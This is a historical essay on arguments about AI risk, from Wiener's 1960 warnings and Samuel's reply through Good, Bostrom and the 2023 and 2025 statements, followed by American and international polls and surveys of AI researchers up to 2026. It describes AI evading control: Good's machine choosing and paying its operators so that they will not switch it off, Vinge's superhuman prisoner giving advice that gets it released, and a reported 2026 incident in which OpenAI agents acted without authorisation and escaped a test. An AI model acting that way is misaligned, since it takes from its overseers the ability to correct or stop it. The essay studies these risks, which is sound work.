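Norbert Wiener, the founder of cybernetics (the study of control and communication in animals and machines), gave a much fuller argument in a lecture in December 1959. *Science* published it the following May as *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (Wiener, 1960). Wiener attacks the popular belief that a machine can produce only what people have put into it. People inferred from this that they could always step in and change what a machine was doing, and they laughed at Butler's prediction that machines would come to rule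 mankind.

Wiener thought the human brain would remain better than machines at the highest kinds of reasoning for a long time, but he warned that a machine can act faster than anyone can understand what it is doing. People may be able to criticise its decisions in principle, but the criticism is useless if it comes after the damage, as when a driver reacts too slowly to avoid hitting a wall.

His evidence was a program that played checkers. An ordinary game-playing machine gave fixed weights to factors such as the number of pieces and their freedom to move, and chose the move with the highest total. The learning machine also stopped from time to time to examine its past games, work out which weights would have fitted the wins better than the losses, and adopt them. After 10 to 20 hours, it could beat its programmer, using tactics that nobody had foreseen.

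Wiener's warning also depended on people giving such machines a purpose that only roughly matched what they wanted, since losing at checkers is not dangerous and the programmer could still unplug the machine. He imagined a bottle factory programmed to maximise output, whose owner goes bankrupt because he learns too late that he should have stopped production six months earlier. He also imagined a machine that learns to fight a nuclear war by playing war games, since nobody could survive enough real wars to train it. If the scoring rules left something out, the machine might win on points and destroy the country it was defending. He concluded that people who start a process they cannot interrupt in time had better be sure that its purpose is what they really desire and not "a colorful imitation of it".

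The bottle factory example differs slightly from the car example because the owner has half a year to act but lacks information. Wiener compared this to a nervous disease in which the muscles work but patients fall over because they cannot feel the position of their limbs. Similarly, an off switch is of little use to someone who does not know when to press it.

Wiener also thought that people wanted machines to be both intelligent enough to help and obedient, as slaveholders had wanted slaves to be, and that the two were incompatible. This is the weakest part of the article. A clever Greek slave might well manage his Roman master, but he had his own interests before he was enslaved, and showing that a machine would acquire interests takes a separate argument.

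### Samuel's refutation

Arthur Samuel, the IBM researcher behind the checkers program, replied in *Science* in September 1960, in a passage abridged in Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes*. He wrote that a machine is not a genie and has no will. Apart from rare malfunctions, he argued, nothing comes out of it that was not put in. Its apparent intentions are the programmer's, or lesser ones it derives from those by rules the programmer has specified. It cannot do anything until someone has told it how to proceed. In his view, anyone who disagrees must believe either in magic or that the human will is an illusion.

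Two years later, Samuel (1962), in *Artificial Intelligence*, called the field "neither a myth nor a threat to man". He explained his view more fully to *Fortune* magazine (Burck, 1964, *Will the computer outwit man?*). Samuel expected that machines would one day rewrite their own rules and even design more powerful machines. But he thought humans would stay on top, because they would have to show the machines how to do this and would need a still greater understanding themselves.

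Much of Samuel's reply misses Wiener's argument, which did not claim that machines have a will. The bottle factory has none, and it still ruins its owner by doing exactly what he asked. Samuel's "lesser intentions" are a fair description of the danger, because a goal that follows logically from an instruction can be one that the person giving the instruction never considered. Samuel did have a good point about blame. If the factory goes on making bottles, somebody wrote a bad instruction, and calling the machine rebellious excuses that person.

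Part of Samuel's refutation still holds for systems that learn. Computers do not work by magic, and people choose the data and the training method and decide what to connect the resulting system to. Whether a machine could have a will in Samuel's sense is still a philosophical question, but Wiener's argument doesn't depend on the answer.

The claim that a machine must be told how to proceed was doubtful even in 1960, and the best evidence against it was Samuel's own work. *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers* reports that he gave the program the rules, a sense of direction and a list of features that might matter. He did not tell it how much each feature mattered, or even whether it was good or bad. The program used the learning method he had given it to work that out in 8 or 10 hours of play. It then played better than he did, using knowledge of checkers that he did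 not have.

His premise that control grows with understanding has fared worse still. In the *Fortune* article he allowed one apparent exception, a machine as complex as the brain that might act independently of people. He had in mind devices such as the Perceptron, an early network whose connections strengthened automatically when it answered correctly. He put the chance of building a reasonable copy of the brain at about the chance of every American having a heart attack on the same night. Burck adds an estimate by others that a copy would cost more than $1 quintillion, at 5 cents a cell and a cent a connection. (Burck's own figures for the brain, 10 billion cells with up to 10,000 connections each, give only about $1 trillion.)

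Samuel may have been right about copying the brain, since nobody has done it. But developers have made today's networks powerful without first understanding how they reach their answers. The agent in the coin experiment, for example, learned a goal that its trainers had not intended. Samuel could have said, correctly, that the goal still came from the training, but that would not have helped anyone predict the goal.

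Samuel did not change his mind. In comments drafted for the mathematician P. R. Masani, Samuel (1981) conceded that computers had become far more capable than Wiener expected, but described an "almost paranoid obsession" with the dangers of automation and judged Wiener's fears largely unjustified. Nothing like the catastrophe had happened by then, but the intervening twenty years were not much of a test because hardly anyone had put a learning machine in charge of anything important.

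Freethink's *AI doomerism isn't new. Meet the original alarmist* uses the episode to argue against today's warnings, saying that Wiener's prophecies did not come true. This criticism fits the essay he drafted for *The New York Times* in 1949 better than it fits his article in *Science*. The essay predicted an industrial revolution of "unmitigated cruelty" as factories shed their workers, and nothing so drastic followed. The article described what could go wrong if people built certain machines carelessly, and gave no date for when it might happen.

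Other specialists disagreed with Samuel from the opposite side. Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, who had written some of the first programs to prove theorems, told *Fortune* that people are as programmed as computers, by their genes and experience. They expected machines to do practically everything a brain can do. Marvin Minsky of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology foresaw an era that intelligent machines might well dominate. Burck placed Samuel near the centre of the field and reported that its members disagreed even about what they had already achieved.

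### Good and the last invention

The statistician I. J. Good, who had worked with Turing to break German codes during the war, supplied the argument that later warnings rely on most. Good (1966), which most writers date to 1965, defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses every intellectual activity of any person, however clever. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design better machines, which could design better ones again, and the resulting "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind. The first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people ever need to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

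Gizmodo notes that people who quote this usually drop the last condition. They also drop the paper's first sentence, which says that human survival depends on building the machine early, so Good is now cited against something he recommended. In 1959 he had written that the explosion might lead to Utopia or to "the extermination of the human race", and that it was important to give the machines the aim of serving people.

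The first step of the argument almost follows from the definition, since a machine better than people at everything is better at designing machines. But the improvements might come slowly, because each one could be harder to find than the last or have to wait for new factories and experiments.

By 1970 Good was answering the proposal that people could simply switch the machine off. In a reply reprinted in Muehlhauser's *AI Risk & Opportunity* (2012), he wrote that the machine could recommend its own operators, see that they were well paid, pick older men with no fear for their jobs, and later replace them with robots. Wiener worried that people would not know when to press the switch. Good's reply, though partly a joke, raised the separate concern that the machine would give them reasons not to press it. He wanted an association to study the problem and hoped that people would have discussed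 the safeguards thoroughly by 1980.

In 1998 he reversed his opening sentence. Writing in the third person, he said he now suspected that "survival" should read "extinction", because international competition would make it impossible to stop the machines from taking over (New Statesman, 2023).

Some who accepted the danger did not want to avoid it. The roboticist Hans Moravec wrote in 1988 that intelligent machines threatened human existence, but that people had little choice except to build them. He reasoned that a virus or an asteroid would arrive sooner or later, and that an advanced civilisation would have the best chance of surviving it. Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and novelist, argued in 1993 that nobody could keep a superhuman machine locked up. He asked readers to imagine being prisoners who thought a million times faster than their guards, and argued that they would eventually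 think of some helpful advice that got them released.

Bill Joy, a co-founder of the computer company Sun Microsystems, brought these ideas to a wide readership in April 2000 with "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us", in *Wired*. He grouped robots with genetic engineering and nanotechnology because all three might copy themselves, so one mistake or one malicious person could cause unlimited harm. These technologies might need only knowledge, whereas a nuclear weapon also needs rare materials and a large organisation. He proposed that scientists give up some lines of research.

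John Seely Brown, who had directed Xerox's research centre in Palo Alto, and the researcher Paul Duguid replied that Joy had looked at the technology and left out society. They argued that governments, markets and protesters all change what becomes of an invention, and had already slowed genetically modified food. But they described how societies have coped with technologies that spread gradually, so their reply is less convincing against something that copies itself, which was the case Joy cared about. The inventor Ray Kurzweil, whose optimism had first alarmed Joy, objected that broad prohibitions would drive research underground, where the least responsible people would carry it on.

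### Mars, paperclips and a poll of fellows

In 2014 the physicists Stephen Hawking, Max Tegmark and Frank Wilczek and the computer scientist Stuart Russell wrote in a newspaper article that creating AI would be the biggest event in human history and might also be the last. Critics could easily dismiss the physicists as lay people on AI, but not Russell, who had co-written the field's standard textbook.

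Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* appeared the same year, and Brundage (2015), in a review, judged it clearer and more rigorous than earlier books on the subject. Bostrom's best-known example, which is older than the book, combines Wiener's bottle factory with Good's intelligence explosion. *The Misfit Prodigy*, a profile of Bostrom, describes an AI system that is assigned to improve a paperclip factory's output, improves itself, and ends by turning the earth, and then parts of space, into paperclip factories.

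Many readers objected that a machine clever enough to do this would know that nobody wanted it to. Bostrom answered that the machine might know that and do it anyway, because intelligence doesn't guarantee that its goal is to do what people want.

Russell made the point mathematically. A system that adjusts many variables to maximise a quantity that depends on only some of them will often push the others to extreme values, because doing so doesn't reduce that quantity or even increases it slightly. If people care about one of those other variables, the result may be terrible even though the system has correctly solved the problem it was given.

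Andrew Ng, then chief scientist of the Chinese company Baidu, gave the most quoted reply in 2015, when he said he did not work on stopping AI from turning evil for the same reason he did not worry about overpopulation on Mars. Ng had a reasonable point about priorities, since the problem was remote and nobody yet knew what the dangerous machines would look like. Russell later answered that developing AI was more like planning to move everyone to Mars without thinking about what they would breathe. Russell's analogy seems more accurate, because by 2015 well-funded companies were openly trying to build AI that matched people in general ability. Ng also misdescribed the worry, which was about competent machines with badly chosen goals rather than evil ones.

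In 2016 Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute for AI in Seattle, tried to settle the matter by surveying 193 fellows of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, who are senior researchers. He gave them Bostrom's definition of superintelligence and asked only when they thought people would achieve it. Of the 80 who replied, none said within 10 years, 7.5 per cent said in 10 to 25 years, 67.5 per cent said in more than 25 years, and 25 per cent said never. Etzioni wrote in *MIT Technology Review* that experts did not think superintelligent AI was a threat to humanity.

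Allan Dafoe, a political scientist, and Russell replied in the same magazine that the poll had no question about a threat. Somebody who expected superintelligence in 30 years and was terrified of it would have counted as unworried. They were right, and their objection refutes Etzioni's headline. His figures do show that few of the fellows expected superintelligence soon, but three-quarters of those who replied expected it eventually, which gives little support to an argument against people who wanted to prepare for it.

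### The signed statements of 2023 and 2025

In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a research organisation in San Francisco, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, like reducing the risks of pandemics and nuclear war. The signatories included Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Hinton and Bengio had shared computing's highest award with Yann LeCun, who did not sign and who publicly mocked such predictions.

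The sentence contained no argument, so people could sign it for very different reasons, but critics could dispute only its ranking of priorities. The philosopher Seth Lazar and the computer scientists Jeremy Howard and Arvind Narayanan did so. They argued that focusing on runaway machines drew attention away from the people and companies that control AI, and that institutions able to deal with present harms would also be the best preparation for later ones. They did not deny that existential risk was worth guarding against. Other critics suspected the companies of wanting rules that would keep out competitors, but that objection does not apply to the academics who signed.

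In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a campaigning organisation that Tegmark helped to found, published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence. The ban would last until scientists broadly agreed that superintelligence could be developed safely and the public strongly supported developing it. Hinton, Bengio and Russell signed again. Most company leaders did not sign this time, perhaps because the ban would have stopped what they were trying to build.

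Dean Ball, who had advised the Trump administration on AI policy, answered that the demand was too vague for any government to carry out. It did not specify which research would be forbidden. It is also hard to show that a machine is safe before anyone has built it. Russell had already answered part of this by saying that the proposal was not really a ban, only a requirement for adequate safety measures. Regulators ask for proof of safety before a nuclear plant opens, but engineers can use physics to calculate what a reactor will do, and AI developers have nothing comparable.

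### The arguments of 2026

Until recently, both sides had to argue from imagined machines or laboratory tests. In 2026, AI companies disclosed that their own agents had taken unauthorised actions, including the escape of OpenAI's agents. Because neither company noticed at first, the escape is close to the situation Wiener described, in which people can still intervene but do not yet know they need to. It is weaker evidence for Good's fear, because people regained control and the agents did not design better versions of themselves.

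Later warnings came increasingly from inside the companies. Employees wrote a letter titled "Pacing the Frontier", Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic with a warning about human survival, and Dario Amodei wrote an essay calling for a slowdown. Unlike Wiener, a professor with no computers to sell, Amodei was asking for a slower pace in the business he runs.

Scientists disagreed with them as quickly as Samuel had with Wiener, though on different grounds. Gary Marcus disagrees with Coxon mainly about timing and expertise. Ng, who treats the agents' escape as a problem for engineers to fix, is closer to Samuel.

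Samuel's position is harder to defend after such an incident than it was in 1960, because he assumed that programmers would understand a machine before it could do anything remarkable. Ng's position depends on a weaker assumption, that engineers will find each fault while they can still repair it. The OpenAI incident fits that assumption, but it also fits Coxon's warning, since people's success in stopping this agent is little evidence that they could stop a more capable one.

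## Polls of the public from 1963 to 2026

Researchers surveyed Americans about computers in 1963, when newspapers had been calling the machines electronic brains for seventeen years. Respondents said how far they agreed with a series of statements. Robert S. Lee, who published the results in *Public Opinion Quarterly* in 1970, found two sets of statements in which people who agreed with one usually agreed with the others. One set described the computer as a useful tool, and the other described it as an "awesome thinking machine" that ran more or less by itself.

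Noble and O'Connor's *Attitudes toward Technology as Predictors of Online Catalog Usage* describes Lee's two beliefs as independent. Knowing that someone thought computers were useful barely helped Lee predict whether that person also saw them as thinking machines. The beliefs were therefore not opposite ends of one scale, and many people must have held both.

In 1963, someone could reasonably conclude that computers were both useful and beyond ordinary understanding. A computer might print that person's electricity bill, and another had beaten its own programmer at checkers. Martin quotes Handlin, who thought most people understood a machine only by what it did, so it seemed like magic and they regarded it with a "mixture of dread and anticipation". Usefulness can even add to the dread, since people give important work only to machines that do it well.

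In a Canadian survey a few years later, 60 per cent of respondents saw the computer as an efficient mathematical machine and 16 per cent as an intelligent one (Government of Canada, 1972). Only 13 per cent said they had any direct contact with a computer, but 72 per cent had something at home that a computer had printed, most often a bill. In the United States, Creative Computing (1976), a hobbyists' magazine and so not an ideal pollster, reported that 80 per cent of adults but only 57 per cent of young people thought computers were best suited to repetitive, monotonous tasks. Computers have since proved suited to much more than that, as more of the young people seemed to expect.

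Worry may have become more important by the 1980s. Morrison repeated Lee's study with students at the University of New England in Australia and published the results in 1983. Lee's largest factor, meaning a set of answers that go together, had been the view of computers as useful tools. Morrison's was a set of fears about computers taking jobs, dehumanising people and gaining power over their lives. The largest factor accounts for more of the differences between people's answers than any other, so it reflects how much the students differed in their fears, not how afraid they were overall. A class in which everybody was equally terrified would produce no factor of fear. Morrison also reported a good deal of concern, but only among students at one university.

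### Human survival and general harm, 1987 to 2023

In April 2015 the Monmouth University Poll in New Jersey asked Americans how worried they were that machines with artificial intelligence could eventually threaten the existence of the human race, and 44 per cent were very or somewhat worried. The poll published the figures with a reassurance from Richard Scherl, a computer scientist at the university, that there was still a huge gap between what machines could do and human-level intelligence.

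When Monmouth University Poll (2023) repeated the question in January 2023, 55 per cent were worried, 11 points more than before, and the share who were very worried had risen from 16 to 25 per cent. The second poll reached only 805 people and had a margin of error of 5.7 points, but the 11-point rise is probably too large to be chance. ChatGPT had been available for two months. The statement on extinction that Hinton and Bengio signed came four months after the poll, so it cannot have caused the rise. People who had heard a lot about recent developments were about as worried as people who had heard little or nothing, so news coverage is not an obvious explanation either.

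Answers to Monmouth's question about harm in general changed much less. In 2015, 42 per cent of Americans thought that AI would do more harm than good to society, and 41 per cent thought so in 2023. Another firm had asked the same question in 1987, when the figure was 39 per cent. But the share who expected more good than harm fell from 20 per cent in 1987 to 9 per cent in 2023, while the share who expected equal amounts of each rose from 29 to 46 per cent. The question begins "If computer scientists really were able to develop computers with artificial intelligence". This wording suited 1987 better than 2023, when 60 per cent of respondents had heard of programs such as ChatGPT.

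In 2018, Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe surveyed 2,000 Americans about "high-level machine intelligence", which they defined as machines that can do almost every economically relevant task better than the median human. *High-level machine intelligence*, a chapter of their GovAI report, says that 34 per cent expected such machines to be harmful to humanity in the long run, including 12 per cent who chose "extremely bad", an answer that mentioned possible human extinction. Another 26 per cent expected the machines to be good for humanity, and 18 per cent didn't know.

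Monmouth asked people whether a possibility worried them, while Zhang and Dafoe asked what they expected to happen. The difference between Monmouth's 44 per cent and Zhang and Dafoe's 12 per cent three years later therefore doesn't show that fear of extinction had collapsed. People can worry about an outcome they don't expect, as homeowners do when they insure against fire.

Zhang and Dafoe's median respondent also gave a 54 per cent chance that the machines would exist by 2028. Yet only 31 per cent supported developing them and 27 per cent opposed it, while 41 per cent were neutral or didn't know. People who seriously expected a machine to outdo them at almost every paid task within ten years would surely have had stronger opinions about it. Many respondents probably gave a number mainly because they were asked for one.

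Support was higher for AI in general. *Support for AI Development* (2024) cites Zhang and Dafoe's finding that 41 per cent of Americans supported developing AI and 22 per cent opposed it. It also reports its own weekly survey from 2020 to 2022, which asked Americans a similar question on a scale from 1 to 7 and found that, on average, they still supported development.

Support for high-level machine intelligence varied widely between groups. GovAI's *Executive summary* gives 47 per cent among people with household incomes above $100,000 and 24 per cent among those below $30,000. Support was 45 per cent among people with programming experience and 23 per cent among those without it. It was 39 per cent among men and 25 per cent among women. Zhang and Dafoe point out that this difference between men and women counts against critics' claim that mostly men worry about advanced AI.

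### Concern since 2021

Pew Research Center has the best recent series, because it has asked nearly the same question six times. It asks whether the increased use of AI in daily life makes people feel more excited than concerned, more concerned than excited, or equally excited and concerned. The figures below are percentages of American adults, from Pew's *American Trends Panel Wave 195* (2026) and, for the age groups, *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026).

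| Survey | More concerned | Equally both | More excited | More concerned, under 30 | More concerned, 50 to 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2021 | 37 | 45 | 18 | 31 | 41 |
| December 2022 | 38 | 46 | 15 | 29 | 43 |
| July–August 2023 | 52 | 36 | 10 | 42 | 59 |
| August 2024 | 51 | 38 | 11 | 39 | 56 |
| June 2025 | 50 | 38 | 10 | 47 | 52 |
| June 2026 | 52 | 37 | 9 | 55 | 47 |

Almost the whole rise in concern came in the eight months after December 2022, and the total has hardly moved since, though headlines about growing concern usually compare the first row with the last. Pew also changed its wording after 2021, when it described AI as programs that learn tasks such as recognising speech or pictures. That description might have made AI sound harmless, but the change probably made little difference, since the newer question produced almost the same answer in December 2022 as the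 older one had in 2021.

Overall concern was flat between 2023 and 2026, but it rose by 13 points among adults under 30 and fell by 12 among people aged 50 to 64. Expectations about jobs may partly explain the rise among the young. The share of under-30s who expect AI to lead to fewer jobs over the next twenty years is now 73 per cent, up from 61 per cent in 2024. Among all adults it rose from 64 to 71 per cent.

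Pew's question concerns daily life, so it is a poor measure of concern about extinction. Pew's data also end on 28 June 2026, before OpenAI disclosed that its agents had escaped a test, so the table would not show any jump in concern after that.

### A new political divide

In 2023, YouGov asked 20,810 adults how concerned they were that AI would cause the end of the human race. Nineteen per cent were very concerned and 27 per cent somewhat concerned. The share who were very or somewhat concerned was similar among liberals (42 per cent) and conservatives (45 per cent). According to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*, that share has since risen to 61 per cent among liberals and is 44 per cent among conservatives.

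Conservatives have barely changed their minds, so an explanation has to account for the change among liberals. They may be reacting to the government. Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026) shows that the share of Democrats with little or no confidence in the government's ability to regulate AI rose from 54 per cent in 2024 to 74 per cent in February 2026. Among Republicans it fell from 70 to 61 per cent. Between the two polls, President Trump, who favours fast development, took office. People who distrust those in charge of managing a danger may well become more afraid of it, but these figures cannot show that this happened.

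Other polls show a smaller divide. In the Politico poll of September 2026, 70 per cent of Kamala Harris voters and 60 per cent of Trump voters saw at least a moderate risk that AI could destroy humanity, according to The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026). In TheBlaze's breakdown of the answers, 17 per cent of each group chose "almost certain", and most of the difference was in the "significant" category, which 26 per cent of Harris voters and 17 per cent of Trump voters chose. CBS News found that views did not closely follow age or party.

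Democrats and Republicans divided earlier over regulation. In January 2023, 70 per cent of Democrats and 36 per cent of Republicans told Monmouth that they favoured a federal agency for AI, though the two sides seem to have been about equally afraid of AI at the time.

### What the wording does

Pollsters produced very different figures for existential fear in 2023. YouGov's total for those concerned was 46 per cent. In May, 61 per cent told Reuters/Ipsos that AI could threaten civilisation (De Gent, *Majority of Americans Believe AI Threatens Humanity's Future, Poll Finds*, 2023). In August, YouGov asked whether AI could someday pose a threat to the existence of the human race, and 75 per cent of Democrats and 78 per cent of Republicans said that it could (the radio station WIOD, *Most Americans Concerned About Rapid Artificial Intelligence Growth*, 2023). Opinion can't have swung that far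 in a few months. The questions differed, and it is much easier to agree that something could someday pose a threat than to say that it concerns you.

In Quinnipiac's September 2026 poll, 73 per cent of respondents were concerned that future AI systems "could potentially threaten human survival", about half of them only somewhat. It would also be wrong to report the 27-point difference between this figure and YouGov's 46 per cent as a rise in fear.

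Politico's total of 63 per cent includes the 26 per cent who saw a moderate risk, and without them it is 37 per cent. The 17 per cent who chose "almost certain" are poor evidence that one adult in six expects AI to destroy humanity. TheBlaze says they believe that AI will almost certainly do so, but The Express Tribune describes the question as being about whether AI could. A person can be almost certain that something could happen and still think it unlikely. Some people also answer online polls carelessly, which tends to inflate extreme answers.

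Asking people to choose between two dangers causes a different problem, because it can hide that they fear both. In the Quinnipiac University Poll, 52 per cent feared human misuse more than autonomous agents. CBS News found the same order when it asked about each danger separately, but most people worried about both. In the Quinnipiac poll, 73 per cent were concerned about survival, so at least 25 per cent of respondents must have had that concern and also feared misuse more. Some of them may have been thinking of people using AI to cause a catastrophe, which Quinnipiac's question about survival does not rule out.

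Whether a pollster offers a middle answer matters too, as four questions about harm and benefit show.

| Poll | What people judged | Negative | Positive | Other answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monmouth, January 2023 | Effect on society | 41% | 9% | 46% equal, 3% don't know |
| Pew, February 2026 | Effect on society over 20 years | 40% | 16% | 31% equal, 13% not sure |
| Reuters/Ipsos, September 2026 | Effect on society now | 39% | 11% | About half not sure or no answer |
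| Quinnipiac, September 2026 | Effect on their day-to-day lives | 53% | 34% | 13% no opinion |

In the first three polls, about 40 per cent gave a negative answer and very few gave a positive one. Quinnipiac reported no middle answer, and both shares were higher, especially the positive one. Many people who say "equal amounts" may therefore lean towards optimism if they have to choose. But Quinnipiac also asked about people's own lives, and people tend to be more hopeful about those.

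The Straits Times reports that the Reuters/Ipsos figure of 39 per cent was up from 36 per cent in August and was the highest since the series began in March. The margin of error was 3 points, so the figure may not have risen at all. Quinnipiac's 53 per cent was little changed from its March poll, despite the summer's incidents and warnings. Those events do not seem to have changed what most people expect from AI in everyday life, though they may have affected people's fear for humanity.

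### Slowing down, and whom to trust

In the Reuters/Ipsos poll, 55 per cent of Americans said that slowing AI development would be good and 13 per cent said it would be bad. Pew had found in February, before the companies called for a slowdown, that 63 per cent thought AI was advancing too quickly and 2 per cent too slowly.

When Reuters/Ipsos made people choose, 73 per cent said developing AI safely mattered more than staying ahead of the rest of the world, and 23 per cent chose staying ahead. CBS News, which didn't make people choose between the two, found that most thought the United States must develop AI faster than China. Someone can sincerely want both safety and a lead over other countries, and the polls can't show which they would give up if a slower pace meant falling behind.

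The answer options in Politico's poll also included arguments. The 48 per cent who chose a pause were also agreeing that AI was "good enough", while 31 per cent wanted development to continue because advanced AI could bring significant benefits. In 2018, by contrast, supporters of AI development outnumbered opponents by almost two to one. Opinion has very probably turned against AI development since then, but the two questions are too different to measure by how much.

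People have little faith in those who would have to manage a slowdown. In the Quinnipiac poll, 74 per cent had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. In Pew's February survey, 67 per cent had little or no confidence that the government would regulate AI effectively, even though most people tell pollsters that federal officials should play a major role.

Distrust of the companies does not make most people dismiss their warnings. The Express Tribune reports that about half of Politico's respondents thought AI leaders were sincere in saying the technology could kill humanity, while 26 per cent thought they were marketing their products. It is reasonable to doubt that a chief executive will act responsibly and still take notice when he says his own product is dangerous.

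### How deep the concern goes

Asking people about AI makes them think about it. Asking them to compare it with other worries is a better test of how much AI is on their minds, though an imperfect one, because the pollster supplies the list. In YouGov's 2023 poll, at least four other possible causes of human extinction concerned more people than AI did. MIT Technology Review reports that Zhang and Dafoe's respondents put data privacy and more sophisticated cyber-attacks at the top of their concerns about AI.

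Chapman University in California surveys Americans every year about what they fear. According to Gazzetta.gr's *Η τεχνητή νοημοσύνη μπήκε για πρώτη φορά στους 10 μεγαλύτερους φόβους*, a Greek report on the 2026 survey, AI has entered the ten greatest fears for the first time. Of the 1,221 adults surveyed in April, 51.9 per cent were afraid or very afraid that AI would harm the political process, the third most common fear. The fear that AI would harm the economy came seventh, with 49.7 per cent. Corrupt officials came first with 61.1 per cent and a new world war second with 58 per cent.

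The headline is less impressive than it sounds, because 2026 was also the first year in which Chapman asked specifically about AI, so fears specific to AI could not have made the top ten earlier. The ranks are also uncertain, since fear that a loved one will become seriously ill was only a tenth of a point behind fear of AI in politics, and the margin of error was almost 4 points. Neither of the AI fears in the top ten was about takeover or extinction.

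People seem to worry less about AI's effect on themselves than on everybody else. The Hill's *Most in new survey say AI could threaten humanity* reports an earlier Quinnipiac poll in which 54 per cent thought AI would threaten humanity and 31 per cent thought it would help, but only 24 per cent of employed people were concerned about AI replacing their own jobs. Pew found a smaller difference in February 2026, when 40 per cent expected AI to be bad for society and 16 per cent expected it to be good, while 31 per cent expected it to be bad for them personally and 23 per cent expected it to be good.

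Personal experience with chatbots is mostly favourable. In Pew's survey, 49 per cent of adults said they use them, up from 33 per cent in 2024, though Pew changed the question slightly. About a quarter use them every day. Among all adults, 30 per cent said chatbots help their productivity and 5 per cent said they hurt it, so roughly six in ten users find them helpful in that way.

Polls give mixed evidence on whether people who use AI fear it less. In the Chapman survey, 46 per cent of people who used AI at least weekly feared its effect on politics, compared with 55 per cent of those who never used it. But use may not be the cause, since people who dislike AI are less likely to try it. Pew's results by age suggest the opposite pattern. Adults under 30 use AI more than older adults do, yet 48 per cent of them expect it to harm society, compared with 37 per cent of people aged 50 and over.

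Library users showed the same mixture of distrust and acceptance in 1984. Noble and O'Connor put a questionnaire on the terminals of a new computer catalogue at an Australian university and received 271 usable responses. Attitudes to computers in general varied widely, but 95.6 per cent accepted the catalogue. That figure overstates acceptance, because people who refused to use the terminal could not answer. Among those who did answer, the most distrustful third said they were somewhat less likely than the least distrustful third to use the catalogue in future.

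High chatbot usage is poor evidence that people are insincere when they tell pollsters they fear AI. A person can fear for humanity and still use a chatbot without hypocrisy, because one person giving it up will not slow any company down, just as one person giving up flying will not slow climate change.

Voting would be a better test, but a voter has only one vote for AI, prices, health care and everything else. Reuters does report that politicians face pressure over AI data centres before the midterm elections of 3 November 2026, because the noise angers neighbours.

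### Outside the United States

Most of these polls cover one country, whose opinions may not be typical. *Exciting, Useful, Worrying, Futuristic* (Kelley, Moessner and colleagues, 2020) surveyed 10,005 people in eight countries on six continents. Respondents widely expected AI to have a significant effect on society and strongly supported developing it responsibly. The four words in the title are the main themes in how people felt about AI, and which of them were common varied by country.

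This is a good reason not to treat American concern as typical of the world. It also fits Lee's finding that people do not place computers on a single scale from good to bad. But most of the researchers worked for Google, which develops AI, and hardly anyone tells a pollster that they oppose "responsible" development. The survey also appeared almost three years before ChatGPT, when most respondents had much less experience of AI.

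## Surveys of AI researchers

Two large surveys of AI researchers seem to contradict each other. In 2023, AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, California, asked how likely AI was to cause human extinction or something similarly bad. The median answer was 5 or 10 per cent, depending on the wording. In 2024, a team at University College London asked researchers what one thing about AI worried them most, and about 3 per cent named existential risk.

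Karanam, writing for the UCL team in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, reports from its survey that human extinction is not what worries researchers. Katja Grace, who leads the other surveys, argues in AI Impacts' *FAQ* that her results disprove the common belief that nobody who works in AI is worried about existential risk.

### Asking for a probability

AI Impacts has run its survey four times since 2016. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, describes the 2023 round. The team searched for the email address of everyone who had published in six leading AI conferences and journals in 2022, and found about 18,500 working addresses. They offered $50 to take part and received 2,778 responses, a rate of 15 per cent.

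Nearly all respondents divided 100 per cent among five long-run outcomes for humanity, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". They were told to assume that machines would one day do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Near the end of the survey, each respondent also received one of three randomly chosen questions about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species".

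| Question in 2023 | Respondents | Median | Gave at least 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extremely bad long-run outcome, if such machines exist | 2,704 | 5% | 38% |
| AI advances cause extinction or similar disempowerment | 1,321 | 5% | 47% |
| Human inability to control advanced AI causes it | 661 | 10% | 51% |
| AI advances cause it within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 41% |

The mean answers to the last three questions were roughly 15 to 20 per cent, much higher than the medians, because some respondents gave very large numbers. The mean for the outcome question was 9 per cent.

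The median probability given for extinction or disempowerment through loss of control of AI was 10 per cent, twice the median for extinction or disempowerment from AI advances in general. These answers are inconsistent, because loss of control is only one of the ways AI advances could cause that outcome and can't be more likely than all of them together. Different people answered the two questions, so no individual contradicted themselves, but the groups were random and fairly large, so differences between them probably don't explain the gap. Naming a mechanism may have made the catastrophe easier to imagine. Since a few words in the question can apparently move the median from 5 to 10 per cent, the difference between those figures means little.

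Respondents may also have written 5 per cent when they meant "very unlikely". Grace and colleagues cite an experiment in which college graduates gave estimates almost a million times lower after seeing the odds of some rare events, such as death by lightning. AI Impacts replies that people who had a tiny probability in mind would enter 0 or 1 per cent, and that many respondents gave 10 per cent or more, which can hardly mean one in a million. This reply is convincing about the large answers, but less so about the difference between 5 per cent and, say, 2 per cent, which few people have practice in judging.

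It is also unclear what respondents had in mind. The phrase about disempowerment covers machine takeover as well as extinction, and AI Impacts lists this ambiguity among the survey's weaknesses. Some respondents mentioned catastrophes other than extinction in their written comments, so a headline about a "5 per cent chance of extinction" probably overstates how likely they thought extinction was.

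The most recent round took place in December 2024, but the results came out only in September 2026. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report, 10 per cent of those invited responded, and AI Impacts analysed 1,580 responses after removing those from people it had invited by mistake. On the general question about extinction or disempowerment, the median answer was 10 per cent and the mean was 18.3 per cent.

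The median doubled from 5 per cent in 2023 to 10 per cent in 2024, probably without a large change in opinion. People tend to answer in round numbers, so a median can jump from one round number to the next when only a few answers change. Across the three versions of the question, the share of respondents who gave at least 10 per cent rose by four or five points, from about 47 per cent to 51 per cent, which was enough to move the median.

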